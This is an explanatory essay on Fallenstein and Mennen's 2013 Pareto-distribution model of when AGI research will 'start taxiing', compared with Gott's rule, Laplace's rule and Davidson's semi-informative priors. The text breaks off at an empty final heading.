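# Fallenstein and Mennen's Pareto model of AGI arrival

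## What did Fallenstein and Mennen set out to predict?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task about as well as a person. It has been an aim of AI research from the start, which Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* dates to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Before that, in 1950, the computing pioneer Alan Turing predicted that machines would pass his conversation test 30% of the time by 2000.

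In December 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI, released a working paper on forecasting when AGI will arrive. It was written by Benja Fallenstein, a research associate at MIRI, and Alex Mennen, a student at UC Berkeley, according to MIRI's announcement, *New Paper*. In *Predicting AGI*, subtitled "What can we say when we know so little?", Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) proposed a probability distribution over possible arrival dates and stressed how weak the evidence behind it was. A working paper is a draft circulated for discussion, so it carries less authority than a journal article.

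### The state of opinion in 2013

A year earlier, in *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) had reviewed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Only 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The only clear pattern was that about a third of the predicted dates (34 of 95) fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

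Armstrong and Sotala had expected this. Experts do well at tasks where they quickly learn whether they were right, and people forecasting a machine that has never existed get no such feedback. They also distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that mostly takes money and effort, and people forecast it tolerably well. Video game release dates, for example, slip, but seldom by an absurd amount. Insight is the arrival of a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They would say only that its age hinted that a proof was not imminent. AI seemed even harder to forecast, because nobody could list the missing insights. Fallenstein and Mennen's model also starts from the idea that a problem's age is a clue to how much longer it will last.

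Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', but this finding rested on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public dataset had no column for expertise. The column they had apparently read that way recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date, and several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the mistake and attributed it to a misunderstanding about the coding. Nobody knew about the error in 2013. Researchers do still disagree. When Armstrong re-sorted the rather thin data by the predictor's field, 27% of the predictions from AI researchers were 10 to 25 years ahead and 23% were more than 75 years ahead.

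Surveys from the same period gave tidier answers. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2014) asked several groups of researchers for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level AI. The middle answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. These years roughly describe a probability distribution over arrival dates: 10% before 2022, 40% between 2022 and 2040, 40% between 2040 and 2075, and 10% after 2075 or never. The distribution's median is 2040, which means that AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then.

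The mean answer to the 50% question was 2081, four decades later than the median, because some respondents chose very distant years (they could choose any up to 5000). The wording of the question also mattered. The economist Robin Hanson had been asking researchers how far their own subfield of AI had come in 20 years, as a fraction of the distance still to go. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of discussion notes from 2014, their answers implied a wait of about 200 years.

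In May 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, posted the essay *When Will AI Be Created?* It started from that week's commentators, some of whom expected AI as smart as humans by about 2040. Muehlhauser distrusted this sort of agreement. According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he suspected that surveys over-sampled optimists. He also thought that extrapolating from faster hardware would probably fail, because much of the difficulty lay in software, where progress is less even and harder to measure. Progress could slow if Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, came to an end, or speed up if incentives changed. He concluded that we shouldn't be confident that human-level AI would take less than 30 years, or that it would take more than a hundred.

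This is sensible advice, but it gives no numbers, so two people could follow it and still differ by a factor of ten on the chance of AGI in the next decade. Fallenstein and Mennen tried to supply those numbers.

### Time to taxi

Fallenstein and Mennen set out to predict when people will have "a clear idea of how much further progress is needed before we ...", which people in 2013 did not have. The phrase comes from their introduction, which MIRI quotes. They compare AGI to an aircraft and write that "we predict when it will start taxiing to the runway". Take-off, the arrival of AGI itself, is a separate matter. They therefore call the quantity they forecast the "time to taxi".

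While a delayed plane stands at the gate and the crew has no news, take-off could be ten minutes away or it could be tomorrow morning. Once the plane starts to taxi, passengers still don't know the exact minute, but they can make a decent guess from the length of the queue. Taxiing marks the point, before take-off, when its timing becomes easier to predict.

The forecasts themselves suggest that in 2013 researchers still had no clear idea how far away AI was. If they had known roughly how much was left, their estimates of the remaining time should have shrunk as the years passed, but the estimates hardly changed. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used, shows a similar spread of remaining times in predictions from before and after 2000. Researchers' answers also depended on the question, with one way of asking producing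 an answer of about 30 years and another an answer of about 200.

The time to taxi is a good target because a model built on ignorance should only cover the part of the problem that people are ignorant about. People were not entirely ignorant about when AGI itself would arrive. An observer in 2013 could be nearly certain that it would not arrive the following week, because nobody had anything close to it. The same observer had much less reason to rule out that somebody would, within a week or a year, find the idea that showed how to build it. The two stages also match Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between insight and grind fairly well. The wait for taxiing is mostly a wait for insight, and what follows is closer to grind, which people can estimate by ordinary means when they get there.

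The price is that the model does not give a date for AGI. For that, a forecaster needs a second estimate:

time to AGI = time to taxi + time from taxiing to take-off

The second term can change the answer a great deal, especially for the near future. Suppose, for illustration, that taxiing has an 8% chance of starting within five years and a 15% chance of starting within ten. If take-off always came exactly five years after taxiing began, the chance of AGI within ten years would be 8%. If the gap were equally likely to be five years or thirty, it would be 4%. Reading the 15% as the chance of AGI within ten years would overstate it by a factor of about two in the first case and almost four in the second.

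The definition has some weaknesses. "A clear idea" is a matter of degree, and it is not obvious whose idea counts when experts disagree. AGI might also arrive with no taxiing at all. If the last missing insight were enough on its own, the second term of the sum would be close to zero. If researchers kept improving their systems without ever being able to tell how far they had to go, the sum would not apply, because the event that Fallenstein and Mennen forecast would never come before AGI.

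### Hazard rates

Understanding their answer requires the concept of a hazard rate, which is the chance, per unit of time, that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard rate for an adult's death rises, since the chance of dying in the coming year goes up with age. The hazard rate for a drinking glass breaking in a busy café is roughly constant, because somebody is about as likely to knock a new glass off the table as an old one. The hazard rate for a reply to an email falls, since most replies come within a day or two, and after three weeks of silence the chance of getting one today is small.

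If an event has a constant hazard, the time already waited doesn't affect how much longer the wait is likely to be. With a 1% chance every year, the median wait is about 69 years, and after 57 years without the event (the gap between the Dartmouth workshop and 2013) the median remaining wait is still about 69 years. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors* is a guide to a later model by Davidson, which starts by treating each calendar year as one trial at building AGI, with the same chance of success in every trial. Nobody knows what that chance is, and Fallenstein and Mennen faced the same difficulty with the time to taxi.

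The shape of the hazard matters even when two forecasters agree on the median. Suppose both expect a median wait of 40 years. The first uses a normal distribution with about two thirds of the probability between 25 and 55 years, which gives roughly a 2% chance that AGI arrives within ten years and less than a 1% chance that it takes more than 80. The second assumes a constant hazard, which raises those chances to 16% and 25%. A falling hazard with the same median raises both further and leaves less probability for the years in between.

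The experts' answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey imply a rising hazard for human-level AI. Counting from 2013, the median answers work out to a little over 1% a year until 2022, about 3% a year from then until 2040, and about 4.5% a year between 2040 and 2075. Fallenstein and Mennen's hazard for taxiing, by contrast, falls from the first day. The two forecasts do not directly contradict each other, because they concern different events. If take-off needs at least a few years of taxiing first, the hazard for AGI starts near zero and then climbs, whatever the hazard for taxiing.

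Fallenstein and Mennen conclude that people who don't know how far off AGI is should model the time to taxi with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a longer wait falls as a power of its length. They therefore recommend giving near-term plans more weight than a bell curve with the same median would suggest.

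## Why would ignorance give a Pareto distribution?

In the Pareto distribution, the chance of a long further wait depends on how long the wait has already lasted. If s years have gone by without the event, the chance of waiting more than x further years is

(s / (s + x))^α

where the exponent α is a positive number that has to come from somewhere else. The event here is the start of taxiing, and s was 57 in 2013 for anyone counting from the Dartmouth workshop. With α = 1, the chance of waiting at least another 57 years is 57/114, or one half. The chance of waiting at least another 114 years is one third.

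The hazard rate is α/t, where t is the time since the start, because a quantity that falls as t^(−α) shrinks at a proportional rate of α/t. With α = 1, the hazard rate was 1/57 in 2013, or about 1.8% a year, and it would be half that in 2070 if taxiing had not begun by then.

Setting the formula equal to one half and solving for x gives the median remaining wait:

median = s(2^(1/α) − 1)

The median wait equals s when α = 1, 3s when α = 0.5, and about 0.41s when α = 2. The mean is less useful. It equals s/(α − 1) when α is above 1, but it is infinite when α is 1 or less because rare, extremely long waits dominate the average.

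### The Lindy effect and Gott's rule

A book that has been in print for 300 years will probably outlast one that came out three years ago. This tendency is called the Lindy effect, after a deli called Lindy's in an anecdote about comedians' careers. Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that people have meant several different things by the term. In the loosest version, older things simply have longer to go, which is true whenever the hazard falls with age. In the stricter versions, the remaining lifetime is always proportional to the present age, which implies a Pareto distribution. If the mean remaining lifetime always equals the age, α must be 2, and if the median does, α must be 1, so no distribution can satisfy both rules.

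An unsolved problem also has a lifetime, which ends when somebody solves it. The Pareto model therefore uses the Lindy effect to describe our ignorance of how far off AGI is.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had already proposed a rule of this kind for almost everything. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit. The visit therefore had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's existence, in which case the Wall had between 2⅔ and 24 years left. It came down 20 years later. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993) sets out the general argument. The chance that something lasts for at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y), which is the Pareto formula with α = 1. For a problem that was 57 years old in 2013, the rule gives a 95%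 chance that the remaining wait is between about 1.5 and 2,223 years.

The rule has done well in tests. Ord reports that Gott tested it on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day the 1993 article appeared, and that all 42 which had closed by 2016 did so inside their 95% intervals. The intervals were also correct for 94% of 313 world leaders. But the top of each interval is about 1,500 times the bottom, so few outcomes would fall outside it. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argued that a better test is the high probabilities the rule gives to very long lifetimes, and these look strange. Under the rule, a woman celebrating her 50th birthday would have a one in three chance of living past 150.

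Caves also found a fault in the reasoning. Once an observer knows the Wall's age, as Gott did, the random timing of the visit has no further bearing on the forecast. The observer should take whatever they already believed about how long such walls last, strike out the lifetimes shorter than eight years, and rescale the rest. This procedure gives Gott's rule only if the observer cannot identify any time scale for the thing in question. Guests at a birthday party can identify one, because everybody knows roughly how long people live.

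I think Caves is right, so the Pareto forecast for AGI needs better support than the claim that 2013 was an ordinary year. According to a machine-written abstract of their report, Fallenstein and Mennen also appeal to dimensional analysis, stable distributions, and Laplace's rule of succession with an unknown hazard rate. The mathematics behind all three is standard.

### Dimensional analysis

Physicists often work out the form of an equation by checking its units. A hazard rate is a chance per year, so its formula must have units of one over time. If the elapsed time t is the only relevant quantity measured in years, the hazard must be α/t, where α is a pure number. This is the hazard rate of a Pareto distribution.

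The same conclusion follows from thinking about ratios. Let g(b) be the chance that a wait which has lasted t years goes on to last b times as long. If no length of time is special, g(b) must be the same whether t is one year or a hundred. A wait that grows sixfold must first double and then triple, so g(6) = g(2) × g(3), and in general

g(bc) = g(b) × g(c)

The only smoothly falling functions with this property are powers, g(b) = b^(−α). Substituting b = (s + x)/s gives the formula at the top of the section. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* proves the equivalent result for probability densities, that a power law is the only distribution that looks the same at every scale.

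A constant hazard produces an exponential distribution, which fails this test. With a hazard of 1% a year, a wait that has already lasted ten years has about a 90% chance of doubling, while one that has lasted a hundred years has only a 37% chance. The chances differ because the hazard sets a special length of time, a hundred years.

The derivation is valid, but it doesn't give a value for α, and it assumes that the problem has no characteristic time scale. This is a stronger assumption than not knowing what the time scale is. A forecaster might be sure that AGI research has a characteristic pace without knowing what it is. Laplace's rule, discussed below, deals with that case.

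### Adding up many delays

Dimensional analysis also doesn't depend on what people are waiting for. Suppose AGI requires a long series of insights, each reachable only after the one before. The total wait is then the sum of many separate delays.

The sum of many independent delays tends towards a bell curve if the delays have a finite variance, which roughly means that extreme ones are rare enough not to matter. This is the central limit theorem. It doesn't apply if the delays have Pareto tails with an exponent below 2, because their variance is then infinite. The sum, suitably rescaled, tends instead to another distribution that, like the bell curve, is stable, meaning that it keeps its shape when independent copies are added. Because delays can't be negative, the upper tail of that distribution falls as a power of the total delay, t.

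The total time keeps the heavy tail of the individual steps because a very long total nearly always comes from one step taking nearly all of the time, rather than from every step running a bit late. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) states that when such variables share an exponent, their sum keeps that exponent and their scale factors add. With ten similar steps, the chance of an extremely long total is therefore about ten times the chance of one step taking that long, but it falls off at the same rate.

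This supports the Pareto shape only in the tail. For example, the Lévy distribution, a stable distribution with α = 0.5, describes how long a randomly drifting quantity takes to hit a fixed barrier, a mechanism Ord discusses as one source of the Lindy effect. Its hazard starts at zero, rises, and then falls. With scale c, the median wait is about 2.2c. A wait that has already lasted 0.1c has a 98% chance of lasting at least twice that long. The chance is 76% at c and 71% at 10c. A pure Pareto distribution with the same exponent gives 71% at every age.

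So the argument works for 2013 only if 57 years was already a long time by the standards of the problem, which is close to what the forecaster is trying to find out. It also assumes the heavy tails it is meant to explain. If each insight arrived at a constant rate, and the rates were similar, the distribution of the total time would approach a bell curve as the number of steps grew, and its hazard would rise. This seems the weakest of the three arguments.

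### Laplace's rule with an unknown hazard

The argument from Laplace's rule starts with a constant hazard, and the Pareto shape comes entirely from not knowing its size.

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace considered an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls. If every mixture is equally likely beforehand, and n draws (with replacement) were all white, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). If each year since Dartmouth without AGI counts as a white ball, the chance of AGI in the year after 2013 is 1/59, or 1.7%, which nearly matches the Pareto hazard with α = 1.

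The trouble is that nothing makes a year the right unit. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, about 52%. As the trials get shorter the answer settles at exactly one half. In general, after T years without the event, the limiting chance of t more is

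1 / (1 + t/T)

This is the Pareto formula with α = 1 again.

Other exponents come from working in continuous time. Let λ be the unknown constant hazard. If λ were known, the chance of waiting more than x years would be e^(−λx). Since it isn't, the forecaster averages this over the plausible values of λ. A convenient choice of weights is the gamma distribution, in which the weight on λ is proportional to λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ). Observing s years without the event multiplies each weight by e^(−λs), because high hazards make such a long silence unlikely. Averaging over the new weights gives

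((β + s) / (β + s + x))^α

Statisticians call this a Lomax or Pareto type II distribution. It is the ordinary Pareto formula with β extra years added to the elapsed time, as if the forecaster had started with β years of observed failure. β has little effect when it is small compared with s. With s = 57 and α = 1, a β of 20 years lowers the chance of the event within 30 years from 34% to 28%.

A cruder example shows why the hazard falls. Suppose the true hazard is 10%, 1% or 0.1% a year, and each is equally likely at the start. The average is 3.7%. After 57 years without the event, the probability of the 10% option has fallen to about 0.2%, and the average hazard to roughly 0.5%. Ord stresses that the change is in the observer, who has learned that the object was probably durable all along, and not in the difficulty of the problem.

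Ord also shows that giving equal weight to every hazard between zero and some maximum produces a Pareto tail with α = 1, whatever the maximum is. If the hazard instead grows in proportion to time, and only the constant of proportionality is unknown, the tail is still Pareto, with α = 2. If the hazard grows exponentially, the effect disappears. The effect also fades eventually if the forecaster is certain that the hazard exceeds some minimum, as in the example with three options, where the average hazard can never drop below 0.1% a year.

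The gamma weights also let us interpret α as the number of "virtual successes", imaginary past events that the forecaster adds to the real count of zero. Adding none corresponds to weights proportional to 1/λ, the natural choice for somebody who doesn't know what units to measure λ in. But with no events on record, this choice fails because the formula gives a 100% chance that the event never happens. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success, which makes α equal to 1. They note that this has the same effect as assuming that the observer is equally likely to look at any moment, Gott's premise, which Caves disputes.

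Fallenstein and Mennen acknowledge that the virtual success makes very low hazards unlikely by assumption, and that the rule therefore gives poor guidance when there were good reasons at the outset to expect a long wait and little time has passed since. Epoch AI makes the same criticism of Laplace's original rule in its guide to Davidson's model. At the time of the Dartmouth workshop, that rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. The Pareto formula is even worse at the very start, where its hazard is infinite. This was less of a problem by 2013, although 57 years is still short compared with the centuries in the formula's tail.

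The argument from Laplace's rule is the most convincing of the three, because forecasters in 2013 really didn't know the rate. It isn't independent of dimensional analysis, though, because it gives the exact Pareto formula only when β = 0, and setting β to zero again assumes that no length of time is special.

### The forecast from 2013

With s = 57, the formula gives these results for three exponents:

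| Exponent α | Hazard in 2013 | Chance within 13 years | Chance within 30 years | Median wait | Wait with a 90% chance of being over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9% a year | 10% | 19% | 171 years | 5,643 years |
| 1 | 1.8% a year | 19% | 34% | 57 years | 513 years |
| 2 | 3.5% a year | 34% | 57% | 24 years | 123 years |

Raising the exponent from 0.5 to 2 roughly triples the chance of taxiing within 30 years and cuts the median wait by a factor of seven.

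The machine-written abstract of Fallenstein and Mennen's report gives different figures, with a 13% chance that taxiing starts within 30 years and a 20% chance that it starts between 40 and 90 years from now. No Pareto distribution can produce both. With s = 57, a 13% chance within 30 years requires α to be about 0.33, which gives an 11% chance for the later period. A larger s raises that chance because the hazard falls more slowly, but even a constant hazard gives only 17%. Reaching 20% would require a rising hazard, whereas the model assumes a falling one.

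The 20% is believable by itself, since α = 1 gives exactly 20% for the period from 40 to 90 years. The abstract gives 13% for the first 30 years, but with the same exponent that is the chance for the first eight or nine. Either the 13% or the period attached to it is probably an error, so the pair is unsafe to quote as the report's forecast.

Comparing the Pareto distribution with other curves shows where its near-term implications come from. All three curves below have a median wait of 57 years, and the normal curve has a standard deviation of 20 years.

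| Curve | Within 10 years | Between 40 and 80 years | More than 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1 | 15% | 17% | 36% |
| Exponential | 11% | 24% | 30% |
| Normal | under 1% | 68% | 2% |

Fallenstein and Mennen's advice to favour near-term plans holds against this normal curve, since their model makes taxiing in the first decade more than 15 times as likely. Widening the normal curve to a standard deviation of 30 years raises its probability for the first decade to about 3%, but also puts about 3% in the past. The exponential gives the first decade 11%, compared with 15% under the Pareto model. Most of the extra probability in the next decade therefore comes from replacing the bell curve with a constant hazard, which a forecaster could accept while rejecting the rest of the model.

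## Which assumptions carry the result, and do they hold?

The Pareto formula with an exponent of 1 gives a 34% chance that taxiing starts within 30 years of 2013. That figure depends on the exponent, on counting from 1956, and on treating every calendar year alike. It also depends on the assumptions that forecasters in 2013 had no other relevant information and that taxiing will start eventually.

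*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough examination of this kind of reasoning. It forecasts AGI itself rather than taxiing, so its percentages can't be compared directly with Fallenstein and Mennen's. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since been told once a year what the inputs to AI research were and that nobody had built AGI yet. He then asks what this person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

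Laplace's rule gives a quick answer. By 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so the chance of AGI in the next year was 1/66, and the chance by the end of 2036 was 20%. Davidson rejects this because the same rule gave AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research. His replacement has four inputs: the chance of success on the first trial, the number of virtual successes, the date when the trials start, and what counts as a trial. If the first trial has a chance of 1/N, then after n failures, with v virtual successes, the next one has a chance of

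1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1.

### The exponent

Scale invariance does not determine the exponent. Weights proportional to 1/λ add no virtual successes and give no usable forecast, so the forecaster has to add something to the record and judge how much.

The virtual successes in Davidson's model correspond to the Pareto exponent. He found in simulations that a Pareto distribution with exponent α, cut into yearly steps, gives the same probabilities as his model with α virtual successes. He chose the number by asking how much a run of failures should change somebody's mind. Suppose the chance of AGI starts at 1/100 a year and 50 years go by without it. The yearly chance then drops to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, to 1/150 with one, and only to 1/105 with ten. The first drop looks too big, since 50 failures in a row are not very surprising at 1% a year,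 and the last looks too small. He settled on a range of 0.5 to 1.

That is a sensible way to choose α, but it is still subjective, and the choice matters in the pure Pareto model. The chance of taxiing within 30 years is 19% at one end of his range and 34% at the other. The choice has little effect in Davidson's own model. With a first-year chance of 1/300, going from one virtual success to half of one lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%. This is because v affects only the second term of the formula, which is much smaller than the first term, N. The Pareto model has no N, so its hazard is proportional to the exponent.

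### What people knew at the start

Caves criticized forecasting from present age, arguing that observers should start from what they already believe about lifetimes and only then take age into account. Davidson gives the example of a new building that has stood for a month. Nobody should conclude that it will probably last about another month, because most buildings last far longer.

The Pareto model gives too high a chance of success in the early years of a problem. With α = 1, a problem that has been open for one year has a 50% chance of being solved in the next year, just as one that has been open for 30 years has a 50% chance of being solved in the next 30. Davidson thinks the chance after one year should be much lower, because people could have guessed before they started that AGI would be hard.

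The model's absurd implications for 1957 still matter even though Fallenstein and Mennen were forecasting from 2013, because if the chance of success had started lower, it would also be lower now. The next table uses the same 57-year clock and one virtual success, and changes only the chance of success in the first year.

| Chance in the first year | Chance within 30 years of 2013 | Median wait from 2013 |
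|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 34% | 58 years |
| 1/50 | 22% | 106 years |
| 1/100 | 16% | 156 years |
| 1/300 | 8% | 356 years |
| 1/1,000 | 3% | 1,056 years |

This is the gamma prior's β, which the pure Pareto formula sets to zero. The effect was modest when β was 20 years, but a first-year chance of 1/300 corresponds to a β of about 300 years.

Davidson's central estimate for AGI is 1/300, within a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100. It comes from four comparisons, all of which he considers fairly weak:

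- He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Allowing for the fact that these are all successes, he gets 1/300, which means a 25% chance within a century.
- If researchers are now trying to build ten transformative technologies, and fewer than 0.5 of them should arrive per decade, each should have a chance below 1/100.
- Developments that transform work and society have been rare enough to suggest a limit of 1/130.
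- Notable mathematical conjectures have had a chance of about 1/170 a year of being resolved, in data from AI Impacts.

The second comparison addresses a reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*. The reader noted that the same prior should work for other technologies of this kind, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality, and that something would be wrong with the prior if it predicted a very large number of them.

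When Epoch AI posted its guide to the model on the forum LessWrong, one reader found part of the model reasonable but called its first-trial probability useless. The reader argued that a "first trial" at building AGI is not clearly defined, so it has no sensible probability, and certainly not one we can use to draw conclusions about every later trial. The first point has a good answer, which is that the first-year chance is only a convenient way to state a belief about a longer period. A chance of 1/300 in the first year could equally be written as 25% in a century, and if trials lasted a month, the same belief would give a smaller chance per trial. (Laplace's rule would give one half for the first trial, whether it lasted a year or a month.) The second point is harder to answer, because the link between early and late trials comes entirely from assuming that they share one unknown rate.

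Taxiing comes before AGI, possibly long before, so its first-year chance should be higher than 1/300, and the 8% in the table is probably too low for it. But even a first-year chance of one in ten only brings the 30-year figure back up to 31%. The Dartmouth organisers hoped to find out how to make machines use language and form concepts, so one in ten would not have sounded ridiculous to them, though most people would have thought it very high.

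### The start of the clock

The starting date should be chosen so that earlier failure is only weak evidence about the chance of later success. The natural choice is 1956, when a research field took up the goal. Davidson also considers 1945, when the first digital computer appeared; 1650, when philosophers were starting to represent thought as a system of symbols; and 2000, when about as much computing power as a human brain's first became affordable (for a billion dollars). The next table applies these dates to the forecast from 2013.

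| Clock starts | Pareto, α = 1: chance within 30 years | With a first-year chance of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 70% | 9% |
| 1956 | 34% | 8% |
| 1945 | 31% | 8% |
| 1650 | 8% | 4% |

The pure Pareto forecast is extremely sensitive to this choice, because the elapsed time is the only thing it knows.

Very early start dates change the forecast less if each year is weighted by the technological progress made in it, because a year in the 17th century involved much less progress than a year in the 20th. Davidson tried this weighting, using French income per person as a guide, and the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 came to only 139 modern years. Adding those to the 57 years counted from 1956 would still lower the Pareto forecast a lot, from 34% to 13%.

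A late starting date for the clock is more plausible for AGI than for taxiing. If AGI needs as much computing power as a brain, failures before 2000 are almost no evidence of how difficult it is. Taxiing needs an idea, which somebody could in principle have had with a slow computer or none at all. But perhaps nobody can tell which ideas work without fast machines to test them on. In that case the clock should start later, and we should expect taxiing sooner.

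### Calendar time

Far more people worked on AI in 2013 than in 1956, and with much better computers. Suppose that scale invariance applies to total research effort, instead of time. The chance that effort can grow b-fold without taxiing is then b^(−α). If total effort grows at a constant rate g, it will have grown by a factor of e^(gx) after x years, so the chance of waiting longer than x years is

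e^(−αgx)

If the model's assumption about scale is applied to effort instead of time, and effort grows at a constant rate g, the wait for taxiing follows an exponential distribution. The hazard is then constant at αg instead of falling. If α = 1 and effort grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014, the chance of taxiing within 30 years is 72%, more than double the model's original forecast.

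Davidson considered a model like this, in which every researcher-year is one trial. He rejected it because a thousand years of exponentially growing research without AGI would leave the forecaster as optimistic as ever about the following year. He prefers to count each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years as one trial. This definition follows from a standard economic model in which each percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last, plus the assumption that each such gain is equally likely to produce AGI. When research grows at a steady percentage rate, every year then contains the same number of trials.

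So calendar years can still be used when research is growing, as long as new ideas get harder to find at about the right pace. The remaining question is whether AI research has grown unusually fast. Davidson compared the growth in published AI papers, about 11% a year over two decades, with 4.3% for research in general. This raised his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

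He also tried counting 1% increases in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. The price of computation had fallen about a hundred-billionfold since 1956, and he expected it to fall another hundredfold by 2036 while spending on the largest system rose to between $100 million and $100 billion. This gave a central estimate of 15%. Part of the increase came from giving half the weight to a late start, on the grounds that AGI might need at least enough computing power to run a human brain for two weeks of debugging. Depending on the measure, replacing calendar years raised his result by a factor of two to four. A similar correction to the taxiing forecast would also bring the event closer.

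Another reader of *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* reached the same conclusion by counting observers. If the number of people interested in the timing of AGI keeps doubling until AGI arrives, about half of them will live within the last doubling, so a typical one should expect AGI fairly soon. This is Gott's argument applied to people instead of years, and Caves's criticism applies to it too. Forecasters who know the date and the state of the field learn nothing more from being among the people asking.

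### A test on mathematical conjectures

AGI's arrival is a single event, so nobody can check the shape of the distribution against it. Mathematical conjectures provide a larger sample. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012), Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette studied how long conjectures had stayed open, including those still unproved. They could not reject the simplest model, in which an open conjecture has a constant chance of about 1% a year of being proved, for an average wait of about 100 years.

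Hisano and Sornette could not reject a constant hazard for mathematical conjectures, but this is very weak evidence that the hazard is constant. Their dataset was incomplete, and the number of mathematicians had been growing roughly exponentially, which would push the hazard up and could hide a decline. They concluded that the data could not reveal the true distribution. A constant hazard would count against the Pareto model, because if some conjectures are much harder than others, the easy ones should be solved first and the hazard for those that remain should decline with age.

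Even a reliable rate for conjectures would give forecasters a starting point for AGI only if they thought the two were similar. Davidson doubts that they are, and ranks conjectures as the least informative of his four comparisons. One academic reviewer of his report disagreed, arguing that the data bear on how often breakthroughs of any kind happen. That argument is stronger for taxiing, which is mostly a wait for insight. Still, even if conjectures in general had a constant hazard, the right forecast for one unusual problem could have a falling hazard, because nobody knows how hard that problem is.

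### Partial knowledge

Under complete ignorance, the next year is the most likely one for taxiing to start. Someone who knows a little about what is missing should often disagree. Suppose three separate insights are needed, all still missing in 2013, and the wait for each follows an independent Pareto distribution with α = 1 and a 57-year clock. The chance of having all three within ten years is the cube of 15%, or about 0.3%. Within 30 years it is 4%. The last insight is most likely to arrive in 2070, 57 years away, rather than in the next year.

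Davidson did the same calculation for AGI from 2020, using Laplace's rule for each missing piece. One missing piece gives a 20% chance by 2036, and three give 0.8%. By 2120 the figures are 61% and 22%, so the relative difference shrinks as the horizon gets longer. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the pieces are independent. In this model, even if researchers had solved 997 pieces out of 1,000, their success would not change the estimated difficulty of the last three.

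Knowing that AGI takes many steps matters much less if nobody knows how many are left. Davidson simulated a sequence of steps, each of unknown difficulty, and adjusted them so that the chance of AGI in the first 100 years matched the simple model's. With ten steps, the yearly chance started very low and overtook the simple model's after about 50 years. From then on the two agreed to within a factor of two. After half a century of work, the forecaster can't rule out that only one step remains. By 2013, 57 years had already passed since the model's start date, so this is a good defence of using a model without a hump.

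It wouldn't satisfy the reviewer quoted above, who thought the report paid too little attention to change over time. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, the reviewer argued, forecasters have to recalculate the inputs after each one. The chances would also change if a government were hostile to AI research, or if a country attacked a rival to stop it from getting AGI first, and ten clever people would probably think of more factors the model leaves out. Davidson accepted that his results were one perspective and not a complete analysis.

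Forecasting the start of taxiing avoids some of this. If people had known which steps remained and how long each would take, the plane would already have been taxiing. But people can know that several ideas are missing without knowing even roughly how long they will take to find, and that is enough to produce a hump in the distribution.

Knowing a latest date causes a different problem. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI needs at least 10^20 computing operations and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40. If each tenfold increase is a trial, Davidson's model with one virtual success puts more than half of the probability below 10^23. The distribution has such a long tail that leaving only 10% above 10^40 requires putting most of the rest near 10^20. Davidson recommends a different distribution in such cases.

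### The possibility that it never happens

Every Pareto distribution implies that the event it models happens eventually. But taxiing might never happen, because AGI could be impossible or could arrive before anyone had a clear idea of how far away it was.

Including the possibility that taxiing never starts, from 1956 onward, shows again how optimistic the model is about the early years. Laplace's rule gives 57 straight failures a chance of only 1 in 58, so somebody who began in 1956 with a 20% suspicion that taxiing would never start should have been about 94% sure of it by 2013. In the pure Pareto model, the hazard is infinite at the beginning, so any suspicion at all would have become certainty.

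A lower first-year chance avoids this. With a first-year chance of 1/300, Davidson found that a 20% probability that AGI is impossible rises only to 23% by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 drops from 4.2% to 3.2%. A forecaster using Fallenstein and Mennen's model can also avoid it by fixing a probability of "never" as of 2013 and scaling down everything else. If that probability is 10%, the chance of taxiing within 30 years falls from 34% to 31%. The model's long tail already partly accounts for "never", since with α = 1 there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 513 years, which for most plans is equivalent to never.

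### Davidson's combined forecast

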